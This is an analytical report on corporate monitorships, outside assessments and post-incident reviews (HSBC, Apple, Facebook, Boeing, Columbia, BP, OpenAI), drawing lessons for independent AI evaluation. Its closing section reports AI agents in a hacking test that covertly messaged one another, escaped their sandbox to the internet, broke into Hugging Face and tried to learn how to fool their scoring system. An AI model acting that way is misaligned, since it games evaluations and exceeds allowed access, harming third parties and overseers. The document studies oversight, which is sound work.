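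One argument for publishing a monitor's report is that a secret report can reassure only those who read it. Publication also lets former employees, rival experts and journalists notice what the monitor missed, which makes it riskier for the monitor to be lenient. It helps other companies avoid the mistakes the report describes, and makes it harder for officials to ignore an unfavorable report or end a monitorship without good reason.

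A numerical example shows who gains and who loses from publication. In the earlier group of 100 companies, 30 have a serious fault. Suppose a monitor working in confidence finds 80% of these faults and reports them to prosecutors, but publication would make staff so guarded that the monitor would find only 60%.

| | Faulty companies found | Prosecutors' remaining doubt after a clean report | Public's remaining doubt |
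|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential reports | 24 | about 8% | 30% |
| Published reports | 18 | about 15% | about 15% |

Under these assumptions, publication halves the public's doubt but lets six more faulty companies escape detection. Secrecy would be better if prosecutors reliably made companies fix everything the monitor found. If prosecutors act on only half of the findings, while publicity would make companies fix all of them, publication leads to 18 repairs and secrecy to 12. The better choice therefore depends on how much publication reduces candour and how reliably prosecutors act on what they read in private.

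The drop from 80% to 60% is invented, and the real drop could be much smaller. Monitors of American police departments regularly publish reports while still working, so monitors can publish and still do their job. But a police force is a public body with fewer commercial secrets than an AI company, and its monitor usually has a judge's backing when someone refuses to cooperate. The candour argument is also weaker where staff must cooperate and the monitor can read internal records directly. It is strongest for reviewers who depend on what people volunteer, as many invited evaluators do.

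There are options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. In *Modern-Day Monitorships* (2016), Root Martinez argued that no single set of rules could suit every monitorship, since organisations as different as Apple and Penn State had used them to deal with very different kinds of misconduct. Secrecy largely defeats a monitorship meant mainly to rebuild public trust, but the case for privacy is stronger when the purpose is to help a prosecutor supervise technical reforms. Her later article, *Public Reporting of Monitorship Outcomes* (2023), argues for telling the public how a monitorship turned out, which requires less disclosure than releasing every report.

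An outcome report could state the number of serious findings, how many the company had corrected and whether the monitor had received all the access requested, without identifying witnesses or revealing security weaknesses. The monitor should write the report, because if the company did, readers would again be relying on the company's account of itself. Someone other than the company should also make the final decision on redactions. Readers would still have to trust the monitor's judgement of which findings were serious, but they would know far more than that a review had taken place.

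## Case records of monitors and assessors inside companies

Court files and official audits add to the memoranda on how a reviewer is supposed to work by recording what reviewers and companies did, at least where someone later sued, appealed or complained to Congress. Five American cases are documented well enough to show who chose the reviewer, who paid, who read the reports and what changed.

### HSBC and the thousand-page report

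In December 2012, US prosecutors charged HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, with failing to guard against money laundering. Colombian and Mexican drug traffickers had moved at least $881 million through it. HSBC signed a five-year deferred prosecution agreement, forfeited $1.256 billion and agreed to accept and pay for a corporate monitor. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Second Circuit Court of Appeals Blocks Release of HSBC Monitor Report* identifies the monitor as Michael Cherkasky, chief executive of the compliance firm Exiger.

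Cherkasky worked for several authorities at once. The Federal Reserve took part in selecting him, according to the Justice Department's summary of a later court case, *Leopold v. DOJ* (2022). He also did similar work for the Fed and for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. In January 2015 he sent a confidential report of about a thousand pages to HSBC, the US government and both regulators, according to the federal district court in Washington in *Leopold et al v. U.S. Department of Justice* (2021).

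Three authorities read the same report, so no single official could quietly shelve it. But they all relied on one man and his team, so all three were likely to miss any problem he missed. State and federal examiners take turns at American banks, which gives better protection against missed problems.

The monitor criticized HSBC even though the bank was paying him. According to a summary prosecutors filed in April 2015, the bank was improving too slowly, and HSBC disclosed in its annual report for 2016 that he had significant concerns about the pace of progress and about possible financial crime. The University of Virginia School of Law's *Second Circuit Ruling on HSBC Deferred-Prosecution Agreement Suggests Judges Are Potted Plants* also notes that the bank itself revealed serious, continuing problems he had found.

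Even so, the Justice Department let the agreement expire on schedule in December 2017 and dropped the charges. Prosecutors may have concluded that HSBC had done enough, or they may have been reluctant to put a bank of that size on trial. The monitor's reports would probably show which, but the public has never seen them.

Two groups of people have tried to get the 2015 report released. The first attempt began in April 2015, when John Gleeson, the judge in the criminal case, told the government to file the report with the court so that he could monitor the agreement. The government filed it under seal. That December, Hubert Dean Moore, an HSBC mortgage customer in Pennsylvania, wrote to ask for a copy. Gleeson ruled in January 2016 that the public could read a redacted version, and HSBC and the government appealed, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Holds That US Deferred Prosecution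 Agreements Are Not Subject* (2017).

The dispute was over whether the report was a "judicial document", one relevant to a court's work, which the public therefore has a presumptive right to see. Gleeson thought it was, because he would eventually have to decide what to do with the case. Patterson Belknap's *Second Circuit Denies Public Access to Monitor's Reports* explains that he also relied on his power to supervise the agreement. In July 2017 the appeals court held that he had no such power. According to Justia's *United States v. HSBC Bank USA, N.A* (2017), the court ruled that supervising the agreement was the executive branch's job, so the report was not relevant to the judge's work.

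So whether the public could read the report depended on whom Cherkasky reported to. If he had reported to the judge, Moore would have had a much better case.

The journalist Jason Leopold and his employer, BuzzFeed, then sought the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. The government withheld the whole report, citing six of the law's exemptions. The district court ruled for neither side in 2021, but in 2022 it accepted that an exemption for bank examinations covered the entire report, partly because the Federal Reserve had helped choose the monitor. The regulator's involvement should have made the monitor more independent of the bank, but it also helped the government keep the report secret.

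In March 2024 an appeals court sent the case back in an opinion by Judge Rogers (2024). Under the Act, an agency must show both that a record falls into an exempt category and that releasing it would foreseeably cause harm. The Justice Department's *Leopold v. DOJ* (2024) lists the second requirement among the issues in the ruling. The district court again ruled for neither side in March 2025, but later sided with the government in *Leopold v. DOJ*. The requesters appealed again, and the Bank Policy Institute, the American Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce backed the government in that 2026 appeal in *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief Leopold v. DOJ*.

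By then the report was more than eleven years old. It would have been most useful to customers and investors in 2015, when HSBC still had the problems it described. If an AI evaluator's contract doesn't settle whether its findings can be published, the evaluator might win the right to publish only after the company has retired the models it evaluated.

### Apple's quarrel with its monitor

In July 2013, Judge Denise Cote found that Apple had conspired with publishers to raise e-book prices. The plaintiffs, the Justice Department and a group of states, asked for an external monitor with a ten-year term (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2014). Cote set the term at two years. The plaintiffs had the main say in choosing the monitor, and Apple could object to their choice but could not propose its own candidate. In October 2013, Cote appointed Michael Bromwich, a former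 inspector general of the Justice Department.

Apple and Bromwich fell out within weeks, first over his fees. Apple had to pay him, but the court's order specified only that they be "reasonable and customary". He proposed $1,265 an hour for himself and slightly less for his colleagues. Courthouse News reports that he billed $138,432 for his first two weeks, about 109 hours' work at his own rate.

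Apple and Bromwich also disagreed about when he could start. The order required him to begin reviewing Apple's antitrust policies and training 90 days after his appointment, but within days he was asking to interview directors and senior executives. In a letter to him, Apple pointed to the 90-day wait and quoted Cote's remark that she wanted the order "to rest as lightly as possible on the way Apple runs its business". Apple had a point, since it was still writing the policies he was supposed to assess. But a reviewer who has never met the people in charge can't easily judge whether a policy suits them, and a company that controls the timetable can use up much of a two-year term.

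Apple asked Cote to suspend the monitorship and disqualify Bromwich. Bromwich responded with a sworn statement to the court supporting the plaintiffs. Cote refused both requests in January 2014.

In February 2014, in the first of two rulings, the appeals court let Bromwich continue but read his powers narrowly. He could check whether Apple had suitable antitrust policies and was explaining them properly to its staff, but he could not look for new violations. Sheedy (2014), in *Apple Gets Half A Loaf Of Bread In “Losing” Appellate Challenge*, thought this would put real limits on the documents and interviews Bromwich could demand.

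In its final ruling in May 2015, the appeals court held, on the limited record before it, that Cote had acted within her discretion in keeping Bromwich, according to FindLaw's *US v. Apple Inc* (2015). Judge Jacobs, who wrote the main opinion, said that some of Apple's allegations "give pause" and that Bromwich's statement to the court looked like "the opposite of best practice for a court-appointed monitor". But he thought Apple and the monitor had enough other ways to resolve disputes that the appeals court didn't need to step in.

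Apple lost both times but still ended up with a weaker monitor. Khanna and Dickinson had the impression that monitors usually win arguments over scope, but this case suggests that a rich company willing to litigate can do better. Bromwich also took the plaintiffs' side in a dispute about his own job and fees, which gives a company a respectable reason to resist any reviewer who does it.

In October 2015 the Justice Department told Cote that she didn't need to extend the monitorship, because Apple had by then adopted meaningful antitrust policies and training. So the monitorship probably achieved what the narrowed order required. But Bromwich had little power to find out whether Apple's executives negotiated any differently afterwards.

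The public knows far more about Apple's monitorship than about HSBC's, including the monitor's hourly rate. A judge had appointed Bromwich, so Apple could take its complaints to the court, and the two sides argued there in public.

### The Independent Foreclosure Review

When American house prices collapsed, mortgage servicers, the companies that collect loan payments and carry out foreclosures, took many people's homes using faulty or improperly signed paperwork. In April 2011 federal bank regulators ordered 14 servicers to hire outside consultants to search their files for mistakes (Evans 2013, *Foreclosure Review*, GAO testimony to the Senate). Two more servicers later came under similar orders. More than 4 million borrowers could ask for a review, according to the GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2013).

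Each servicer chose and paid its own consultant, subject to the regulators' approval, and the regulators oversaw the work. This looks a lot like pollution auditing in Gujarat before the reform, and it gave the consultants the same temptation to go easy on the client. But consultants paid for their time also gain from a long, complicated review, which is the danger Khanna and Dickinson saw in paying monitors by the hour.

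The review became long and complicated. By early 2013 the consultants had collected roughly $2 billion in fees, and hardly any borrowers had received compensation. That January the regulators began to call off the review. According to the GAO's *Foreclosure Review* (2014), they eventually ended the file reviews at all but one servicer and instead required the others to pay $3.9 billion in cash to about 4.4 million borrowers and provide $6 billion in other help, such as easier loan terms.

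The cash averaged about $890 per borrower, while the consultants had cost about $450 per borrower. Servicers sorted borrowers into broad categories, and the payments ranged from $300 to $125,000. The payments weren't proportional to the harm each borrower had suffered, because in most cases nobody had finished assessing it. Two people in the same category could get the same cheque even if the bank had wrongly evicted only one of them.

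In 2013 the GAO blamed the failure on the complexity of the reviews, overly broad guidance, and regulators who did too little to check that different consultants were working in the same way, not on dishonest consultants. The regulators had wanted to find as many harmed borrowers as possible and to treat similar borrowers alike. The second aim was probably unachievable from the start, because several consulting firms were each interpreting vague instructions for a different bank. American Banker's *Five Takeaways from GAO's Tough Criticism of Independent Foreclosure Reviews* summed up a leaked draft of the report as calling the process disorganised, ineffective and inconsistent.

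It is therefore hard to say how much harm the banks did by choosing their own consultants. Regulators could have picked every consultant themselves and still had most of these problems. They first needed a common definition of an error, a common method for sampling files and a small trial run before anyone opened 4 million cases.

The GAO tested the regulators' main assumptions about the settlement that replaced the review and found the amount generally reasonable, according to Orrick's *GAO Recommends Enhanced Oversight Of Independent Foreclosure Review Settlements* (2014). It was less satisfied with the $6 billion in other help, because the regulators had set no specific objectives for that part and hadn't looked at how much help servicers were already giving. A bank might therefore have received credit for help it would have given anyway.

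AI evaluators could repeat this problem. If each AI company hires a different evaluator with different instructions, nobody will be able to tell whether company A is safer than company B or just had a more lenient evaluator.

### Facebook's clean assessments

Facebook's 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required an outside assessment every two years for twenty years, the agency's usual pattern. Facebook chose and paid the assessor, the accounting firm PwC. The FTC was supposed to approve and oversee the process, but the Daily Herald reports that even the agency's leaders and veterans recognised the potential conflicts of interest. William Kovacic, a former FTC commissioner, told the paper that the country had been trying to do this work "on the cheap".

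During these assessments, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly through an app that collected information about the friends of people who installed it. *FOIA Cases*, by EPIC, a privacy group that sued to obtain the assessments, dates the collection to between 2014 and 2016. Facebook learned of it in 2015.

PwC's assessment for the two years to February 2017 nevertheless found that Facebook's privacy controls were working well enough to give "reasonable assurance" that users' information was protected. PwC based this conclusion on the privacy programme "set forth in Management's Assertion", which was a description by Facebook's own management. MediaPost's *Facebook Received Positive Audit, Despite Cambridge Analytica Data Transfers* quotes the opinion in full.

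In an assessment of this type, managers first describe the company's controls in writing and assert that the controls are adequate and that the company operates them. The assessor then tests whether the company does what the managers described. Suppose one of the listed controls is that every outside developer must accept Facebook's data policy before launching an app. The assessor picks a sample of apps, finds that all their developers clicked "accept", and passes the control. If no control on the list involves checking what developers do with the data afterwards, the assessor has no reason to check it either.

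When a company's managers list the risks an assessor will examine, a clean report can be entirely accurate and still give no reassurance about any risk they left out, because the assessor could not have found problems there. The company can get this result without bribing or bullying anyone.

The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook had used deceptive disclosures and settings to undermine users' privacy choices and had dealt inadequately with apps it knew were breaking its rules. Facebook paid a $5 billion penalty. By then, PwC had changed its verdict. In its next assessment, which ran to February 2019, PwC found that Facebook had not properly implemented the required safeguards, according to The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy*.

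PwC was still assessing Facebook under the same order, and Facebook was still paying. It seems more likely that PwC looked harder than that Facebook's controls got worse in those two years. After the scandal broke in March 2018, another mistaken clean report would have been easy to expose and very damaging to PwC. In the terms of the earlier model, q and L had risen sharply. The public would have benefited more if they had been that high in 2015.

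Since the 2019 settlement, Facebook's assessor has had to gather facts, take samples and run tests independently, and may not rely mainly on what managers assert. Facebook still pays the assessor, but the FTC approves the assessor and can remove one it doesn't trust. Facebook may not mislead the assessor, who also reports every quarter to a committee of independent directors.

There is some sign that this helped. In May 2023 the FTC announced that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and it used those findings to argue for tighter restrictions on the company, by then renamed Meta. The new assessor was also a different firm and knew it was under close public scrutiny, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the new rules. But the change did not require anyone other than the company to pay the assessor.

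An AI company's published safety policy is the equivalent of management's assertion. An evaluator who checks only whether the company followed that policy will miss any danger the policy doesn't mention.

### Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation safety regulator, about MCAS, flight-control software on the 737 MAX that could push the plane's nose down. Boeing signed a three-year deferred prosecution agreement worth about $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines.

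The Justice Department's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with Boeing did not require a monitor, and it gives the reasons. Prosecutors had decided that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. Other Boeing employees had told different FAA officials about the software change. Boeing was also improving its compliance programme and had promised to report its own progress to prosecutors.

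This follows fairly closely the approach Arlen and Kahan recommend, so it matters whether the facts were right. One of the pilots later went on trial, argued that he was a scapegoat for wider failings at Boeing, and was acquitted. The judge in Boeing's case wrote in 2025 that the government's own charges were aimed at the company's culture. If the culture was the problem, the main reason for not requiring a monitor was mistaken.

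In January 2024, two days before the agreement was due to expire, a panel blew off the side of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. Boeing had reported on itself for three years, but that May prosecutors found that it had broken the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme against fraud, according to the case history in the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

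Boeing then agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor. The plea never took effect, and the 2025 agreement that replaced it provided for a compliance consultant instead. The table compares the terms of the Justice Department's *Government Status Report and Proposed Plea Agreement* (2024) and its *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025).

| | Monitor in the 2024 plea | Consultant in the 2025 agreement |
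|---|---|---|
| Selection | Prosecutors advertise the job and shortlist six candidates, and Boeing may strike one | Boeing proposes one candidate, whom prosecutors approve or reject |
| Term | Three years | Two years |
| Who pays | Boeing | Boeing |
| Reports | Yearly, to prosecutors | At least two, to prosecutors |
| What the public sees | A summary of each yearly report | Nothing, unless prosecutors decide otherwise or the law requires it |
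| Wait before Boeing may hire the reviewer | Three years | Two years |

The 2024 terms were better than those of most monitorships on selection and publication. Under the Criminal Division's usual rules, the company draws up the shortlist of candidates, but here prosecutors would have drawn it up. The public summaries would have been an improvement on the HSBC case.

Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2024), he gave two reasons, both about the monitor. One was a clause saying that prosecutors would choose the monitor in keeping with the Justice Department's commitment to diversity and inclusion. Prosecutors told him they would choose entirely on merit, and that "diversity" included looking beyond former department officials. He did not believe they would disregard race, and he thought the clause would damage public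 confidence in the choice.

His other reason was that the plea gave the court too small a role. Prosecutors would choose the monitor and receive the reports, and Boeing's probation required it to hire a monitor but not to follow the monitor's advice. Families of the victims wanted the court to choose the monitor and receive the reports, and O'Connor largely agreed with them. He wrote that the government had already overseen Boeing for three years and that, assuming Boeing had broken the agreement, this oversight had failed.

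Under the families' proposal, a judge could have punished Boeing for ignoring the monitor, and the monitor's reports might well have counted as judicial documents, unlike HSBC's. But O'Connor could only accept or reject the deal in front of him. After he rejected it and a new administration took office, Boeing and the government returned with a weaker deal.

Under the 2025 agreement, prosecutors must judge Boeing's candidate solely on expertise and on written assurances that the candidate has no interest in the company and won't join it for two years afterwards. They therefore can't reject someone for having a reputation for leniency.

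The consultant does have some protection. The consultant must report apparent crimes directly to prosecutors, not to Boeing, and must also tell prosecutors if Boeing withholds necessary information without a good reason. Boeing may not retaliate. Many contracts for AI evaluators could copy these three terms.

The government asked O'Connor to dismiss the charge, and in November 2025 he reluctantly did. In *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2025), he wrote that the agreement "does not even pretend to address the need for a truly independent compliance monitor". He pointed out that the government had first insisted Boeing could not fix its culture alone, but now trusted it to do so with help from a consultant Boeing had picked. However, the law did not let him refuse just because he disagreed with the prosecutors' judgement. The families appealed, and lost in March 2026 and again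 in May.

A monitor at Boeing in 2021 probably would not have prevented the accident in 2024. The monitor would have checked whether Boeing's staff were honest with regulators, but the panel blew off because workers had left out the bolts meant to hold it in place. The 2025 agreement makes the same division explicit, leaving safety to the FAA and barring the consultant from reviewing Boeing's design, engineering or manufacturing decisions. By contrast, after an explosion at a BP refinery in 2005, an outside review panel examined process safety itself.

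The division is defensible, since a lawyer who specialises in fraud shouldn't overrule aircraft engineers, and aviation already has a strong safety regulator. AI has no equivalent of the FAA, so if an AI company's reviewer checks only whether the company is honest and follows its own procedures, there may be nobody outside the company checking whether the model is safe.

### Comparing the five cases

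These cases are documented because they went badly or ended in a dispute. A monitor who quietly gets the company to fix its problems and then leaves will rarely appear in a court file. Suppose that 20 out of 100 monitorships fail, and that half of the failures but only 5% of the successes end up in court or in the newspapers. Someone who studies the well-known cases will find 10 failures and 4 successes, and may conclude that 71% of monitorships fail when the true figure is 20%.

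We also can't know what each company would have done under another arrangement. HSBC had a tough monitor and still had serious problems years later, but they might have been worse without him. Boeing had no monitor from 2021 to 2024 and broke its agreement, but it might have done so even with one. Comparing five cases that differ in industry, offence and decade can't show how much difference a monitor makes. The rough estimate by Gallo and colleagues that monitors cut violations by about a fifth is a better guide to the average effect.

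Cases are more useful for showing how an arrangement can fail. One clean assessment during the Cambridge Analytica affair is enough to prove that a respectable firm can follow the rules of its assignment and still miss a very serious problem.

| Case | Who chose the reviewer | Who paid | Who received the findings | Access and publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSBC, from 2012 | US authorities, including the Federal Reserve | HSBC | HSBC, prosecutors, US and British regulators | Enough access for a thousand-page report, which the courts kept secret | Critical findings; prosecutors dropped the charges on schedule |
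| Apple, 2013–2015 | Judge, on the plaintiffs' recommendation | Apple, at up to $1,265 an hour | Judge and plaintiffs | Courts limited documents and interviews; disputes were public | Apple adopted antitrust policies and training |
| Foreclosure review, 2011–2013 | The servicers, with regulators' approval | The servicers, roughly $2 billion in all | Regulators | Loan files; inconsistent methods | Regulators replaced nearly all the reviews with payments |
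| Facebook, 2012–2019 | Facebook, under FTC oversight | Facebook | FTC | Tests built on managers' own description; outsiders obtained copies through records requests | Clean result during a huge data leak; tougher order in 2019 |
| Boeing, from 2025 | Boeing, with prosecutors' approval | Boeing | Prosecutors and Boeing | No review of engineering; reports not public | Two-year term still running in 2026 |

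The company paid in all five cases, yet the reviewers ranged from severe to oblivious, so payment by the company can't explain the difference. Who chose the reviewers fits the pattern somewhat better. Public authorities chose the monitors at HSBC and Apple, and both monitors were willing to antagonise the company. PwC, which Facebook had chosen, turned critical only after the scandal. The foreclosure consultants are harder to fit into this pattern, because any reviewer could have failed with such vague instructions.

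As in Gujarat, results also depended on whether the authority behind the reviewer was willing to act. In the HSBC case, the authority was told of problems for years and let the agreement lapse. In the Facebook case, the authority did little until journalists exposed the leak, although it had the right to ask PwC harder questions at any time.

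## Independent reviews after an incident

Monitors and assessors look for faults that may not exist, but a post-incident reviewer has to explain harm that has already happened, so nobody expects a clean report. The danger is that the report will describe the immediate cause accurately but leave out the managers who let the incident happen.

A post-incident review is genuine if the reviewers could have found the cause anywhere in the organisation. Outsiders can usually find out who wrote the mandate, whether the reviewers could widen it, what raw evidence they saw, whether the full report was published, and whether anyone tracked what the organisation did next. Two accident reviews from the 2000s and two reviews at OpenAI show how informative these five tests are.

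### The four cases

On 1 February 2003, the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch and made a hole that let in hot gas. NASA, the US space agency, activated an investigation board the same morning. The House Committee on Science's hearing record, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2004), reprints the board's summary. After nearly seven months, the board gave NASA's history and culture as much weight as the foam. It blamed schedule pressure, reliance on past success, and barriers inside NASA that blocked safety information and stifled disagreement.

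In March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel on safety at its five American refineries. James Baker, a former secretary of state, chaired the panel. Its January 2007 report concluded that BP had treated a falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that it was also controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

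OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and he returned within days under a deal that replaced most of the directors. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw a review by the law firm WilmerHale. According to a short summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found a breakdown in trust and concluded that the old board had the right to dismiss Altman but that his conduct had not made it necessary.

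The fourth case is the Hugging Face breach. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems, with some of the usual safeguards turned off. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task, and it intended to keep them apart from one another and off the internet. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Some of these agents found a way to leave one another messages, and then a way to get online. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

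Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published separate reports on 26 August. OpenAI's 37-page report covered the months before the breach, the attack and the company's planned fixes. The outside groups' 91-page report covered what the agents did and why. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the attackers were copies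 of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has released. The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

The two reports emphasize different motives. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary of its findings, described agents' attempts to look up answers online as a primary driver of the incident. METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers within hours. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scoring system, which they wrongly believed would also check how they had got those answers. OpenAI also described this belief, but as one factor among several.

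The difference affects the remedy. A company worried about stolen answers can hide them better, but if its agents are trying to make cheating look honest, it also has to worry about whether they could fool its monitors. Somewhat reassuringly, the Redwood member of the team wrote in his summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

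| Test | Columbia board | Baker Panel | WilmerHale | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the mandate? | NASA, then largely the board itself | BP, on a federal agency's recommendation | A committee of OpenAI's new board | OpenAI and METR; OpenAI set the dates |
| Could the reviewers widen it? | Yes | Not beyond the US refineries | Not publicly known | No |
| What raw evidence did they see? | Wreckage, documents, staff and their own tests | Refineries, documents and staff | Documents and interviews, according to OpenAI | About 1,300 agent transcripts, but not the main model |
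| Is the full report public? | Yes, except for confidential witness statements | Yes | No | Yes, with redactions |
| Did an outsider track the follow-up? | Yes | Yes, for five years | Not publicly | Not as part of this review |

### Who wrote the mandate

After losing the shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA drew up a list of government posts, such as the air force's chief of safety, whose holders would investigate the next disaster. This kept NASA from picking sympathetic investigators after the Columbia accident. But according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Investigation* (2003), NASA's administrator, Sean O'Keefe, named the board's chair, Admiral Harold Gehman, and NASA also supplied its first administrators and its lawyer. The Los Angeles Times (2003) reported that many of the original members had close ties to the agency.

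Sixteen House Democrats asked President Bush to have the charter redrafted, and NASA revised it the same day. In a letter printed by SpaceNews (2003), Representative Bart Gordon called the changes "a step in the right direction" but said they did not make the board independent enough. After a congressional hearing, NASA amended the charter again. According to SpaceNews, the amendment removed any requirement, "real or perceived", for Gehman to coordinate with NASA or wait for its approval.

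The board had also asked for a new charter that would give it its own staff, budget and records, the power to add members, and the right to publish dissenting opinions. O'Keefe agreed and signed the charter on 18 February. The board grew to 13 members, including a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, a historian of space policy and the former astronaut Sally Ride. NASA still funded the work, but through a separate budget that Gehman oversaw.

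The board became independent in less than three weeks, partly because members of Congress, which controls NASA's budget, objected immediately. At OpenAI, Congress responded too late to affect the terms of the outside inquiry. Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman* (2026) appeared two weeks after METR published. It cites reports that OpenAI had restricted the inquiry and calls for mandatory audits.

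The Chemical Safety Board could not give BP orders, but it publicly recommended what the panel should examine, and BP would have looked bad if it had chosen an easier subject. BP still appointed the panel and paid for it.

At OpenAI, Taylor and Summers chose the law firm and received its findings. They had played no part in dismissing Altman, which counts in their favour. But they had joined the board under the deal that brought him back, so a finding that he was unfit to run the company would have undermined that deal.

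METR had more say in its mandate. Shortly before the agreement, it had published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer, and six of the seven questions it agreed with OpenAI on 29 July closely resembled ones on that list. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. That was a fair question, and METR found that the impossible tasks had driven agents to look for ways to cheat.

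But the agreement left out three questions on METR's list: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes. METR could therefore explain the agents' conduct in detail, but its mandate covered little of what the people in charge of them had done.

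### Whether the reviewers could widen it

O'Keefe's new charter let the Columbia board pursue "whatever avenue you deem appropriate". Its members had decided early that the accident was probably not a random event, and they looked into NASA's budgets, politics and history. Congressional committees also asked for a review of the whole shuttle programme since its inception. If the board had been asked only why the wing failed, it could have answered correctly and still missed half of what it eventually considered the cause.

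The Baker Panel examined BP's five US refineries and how the corporation oversaw them, but not its drilling. On 20 April 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon rig, killing 11 workers and causing an enormous oil spill. Managers from BP and the rig's owner, Transocean, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without a serious personal injury. The panel had warned BP three years earlier against using injury rates to judge the risk of a major accident.

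A wider review might not have prevented the blowout, which also involved mistakes by BP's contractors. There was a reasonable case for the limit, because refineries and offshore wells need different expertise. But once the panel had found that senior managers misunderstood how to measure this kind of safety, the natural next step was to ask whether they were making the same mistake elsewhere in the company, and the panel's mandate gave it no way to investigate that.

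The same problem arose in the Hugging Face inquiry. OpenAI's technical report gives dates for several early warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to trace suspicious activity to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop. On 4 July, the agents' heavy use of a shared service crashed it. The security team took the service offline, found signs of a serious compromise and made repairs, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI wrote that the leaders handling the response had not understood that the agents were communicating.

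Some employees had therefore known for weeks about something that the people in charge did not. The Columbia board thought communication failures like this were as important as the foam. But no outside reviewer had a mandate to ask why the information hadn't reached the people in charge, even though the June alert fell within the dates OpenAI had set for METR's inquiry.

OpenAI said it was still reviewing this itself. It wrote in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report only that they "could have". The first wording comes closer to admitting fault. An outside reviewer with a wider mandate could have judged which was right.

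The earlier formula shows how much a narrow mandate weakens the evidence from a clean report. Suppose that after an incident, a reader thinks there is a 60% chance of a serious fault in how a company is run. If a reviewer who finds 90% of such faults can look anywhere and finds none, the reader's estimate falls to 13%. If the mandate covers only the parts of the company where 40% of such faults would occur, the same reviewer would find only 36% of them, and a clean report would lower the estimate only to 49%.

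The main advantage of a narrow mandate is speed. METR published six weeks after the attack, while the Baker Panel took over a year. An AI company might release several new models in that time, so a quick report on the agents' behaviour was worth having. METR also listed the excluded subjects prominently, so careful readers would not mistake the report for a verdict on OpenAI's management. But a broader review should follow a quick, narrow one, and OpenAI reserved the broader review for itself.

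### Access to raw evidence

Gehman's board had more than 120 staff, and about 400 NASA engineers supported them. More than 25,000 people searched the ground for wreckage. The investigators examined over 30,000 documents and held more than 200 formal interviews.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also describes two safeguards that don't depend on its size. A board member signed each request to NASA, and only that member could decide whether the answer was good enough. A separate team of technical experts advised the board on when to verify NASA's analysis, and ran its own tests where necessary. In late February, Gehman asked O'Keefe to reassign senior shuttle managers who had been involved in the flight.

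The Baker Panel visited the refineries, interviewed hundreds of people and surveyed the workforce. It helped to hear from both managers and the people who ran the equipment, because managers might have given a rosier account. According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale reviewed over 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with the former directors. Outsiders can learn little from these figures about what the documents contained or whether anything was missing.

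Three people from METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not run the internal model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had blocked access to it, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it kept the investigators from testing how the model behaved when they changed the task. They also couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure records directly and had to ask staff for specific data.

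The reviewers got much better evidence by checking whether what they had was complete. On the first visit, which OpenAI had planned as the only one, OpenAI gave them about 80 agent transcripts and then about 200 more, chosen by searching for signs of intrusion. To see how much was missing, METR took a random sample of messages from the agents' message board and checked whether the transcripts included the agents that wrote them. It could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack to those transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and found six, and its own larger check suggested that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

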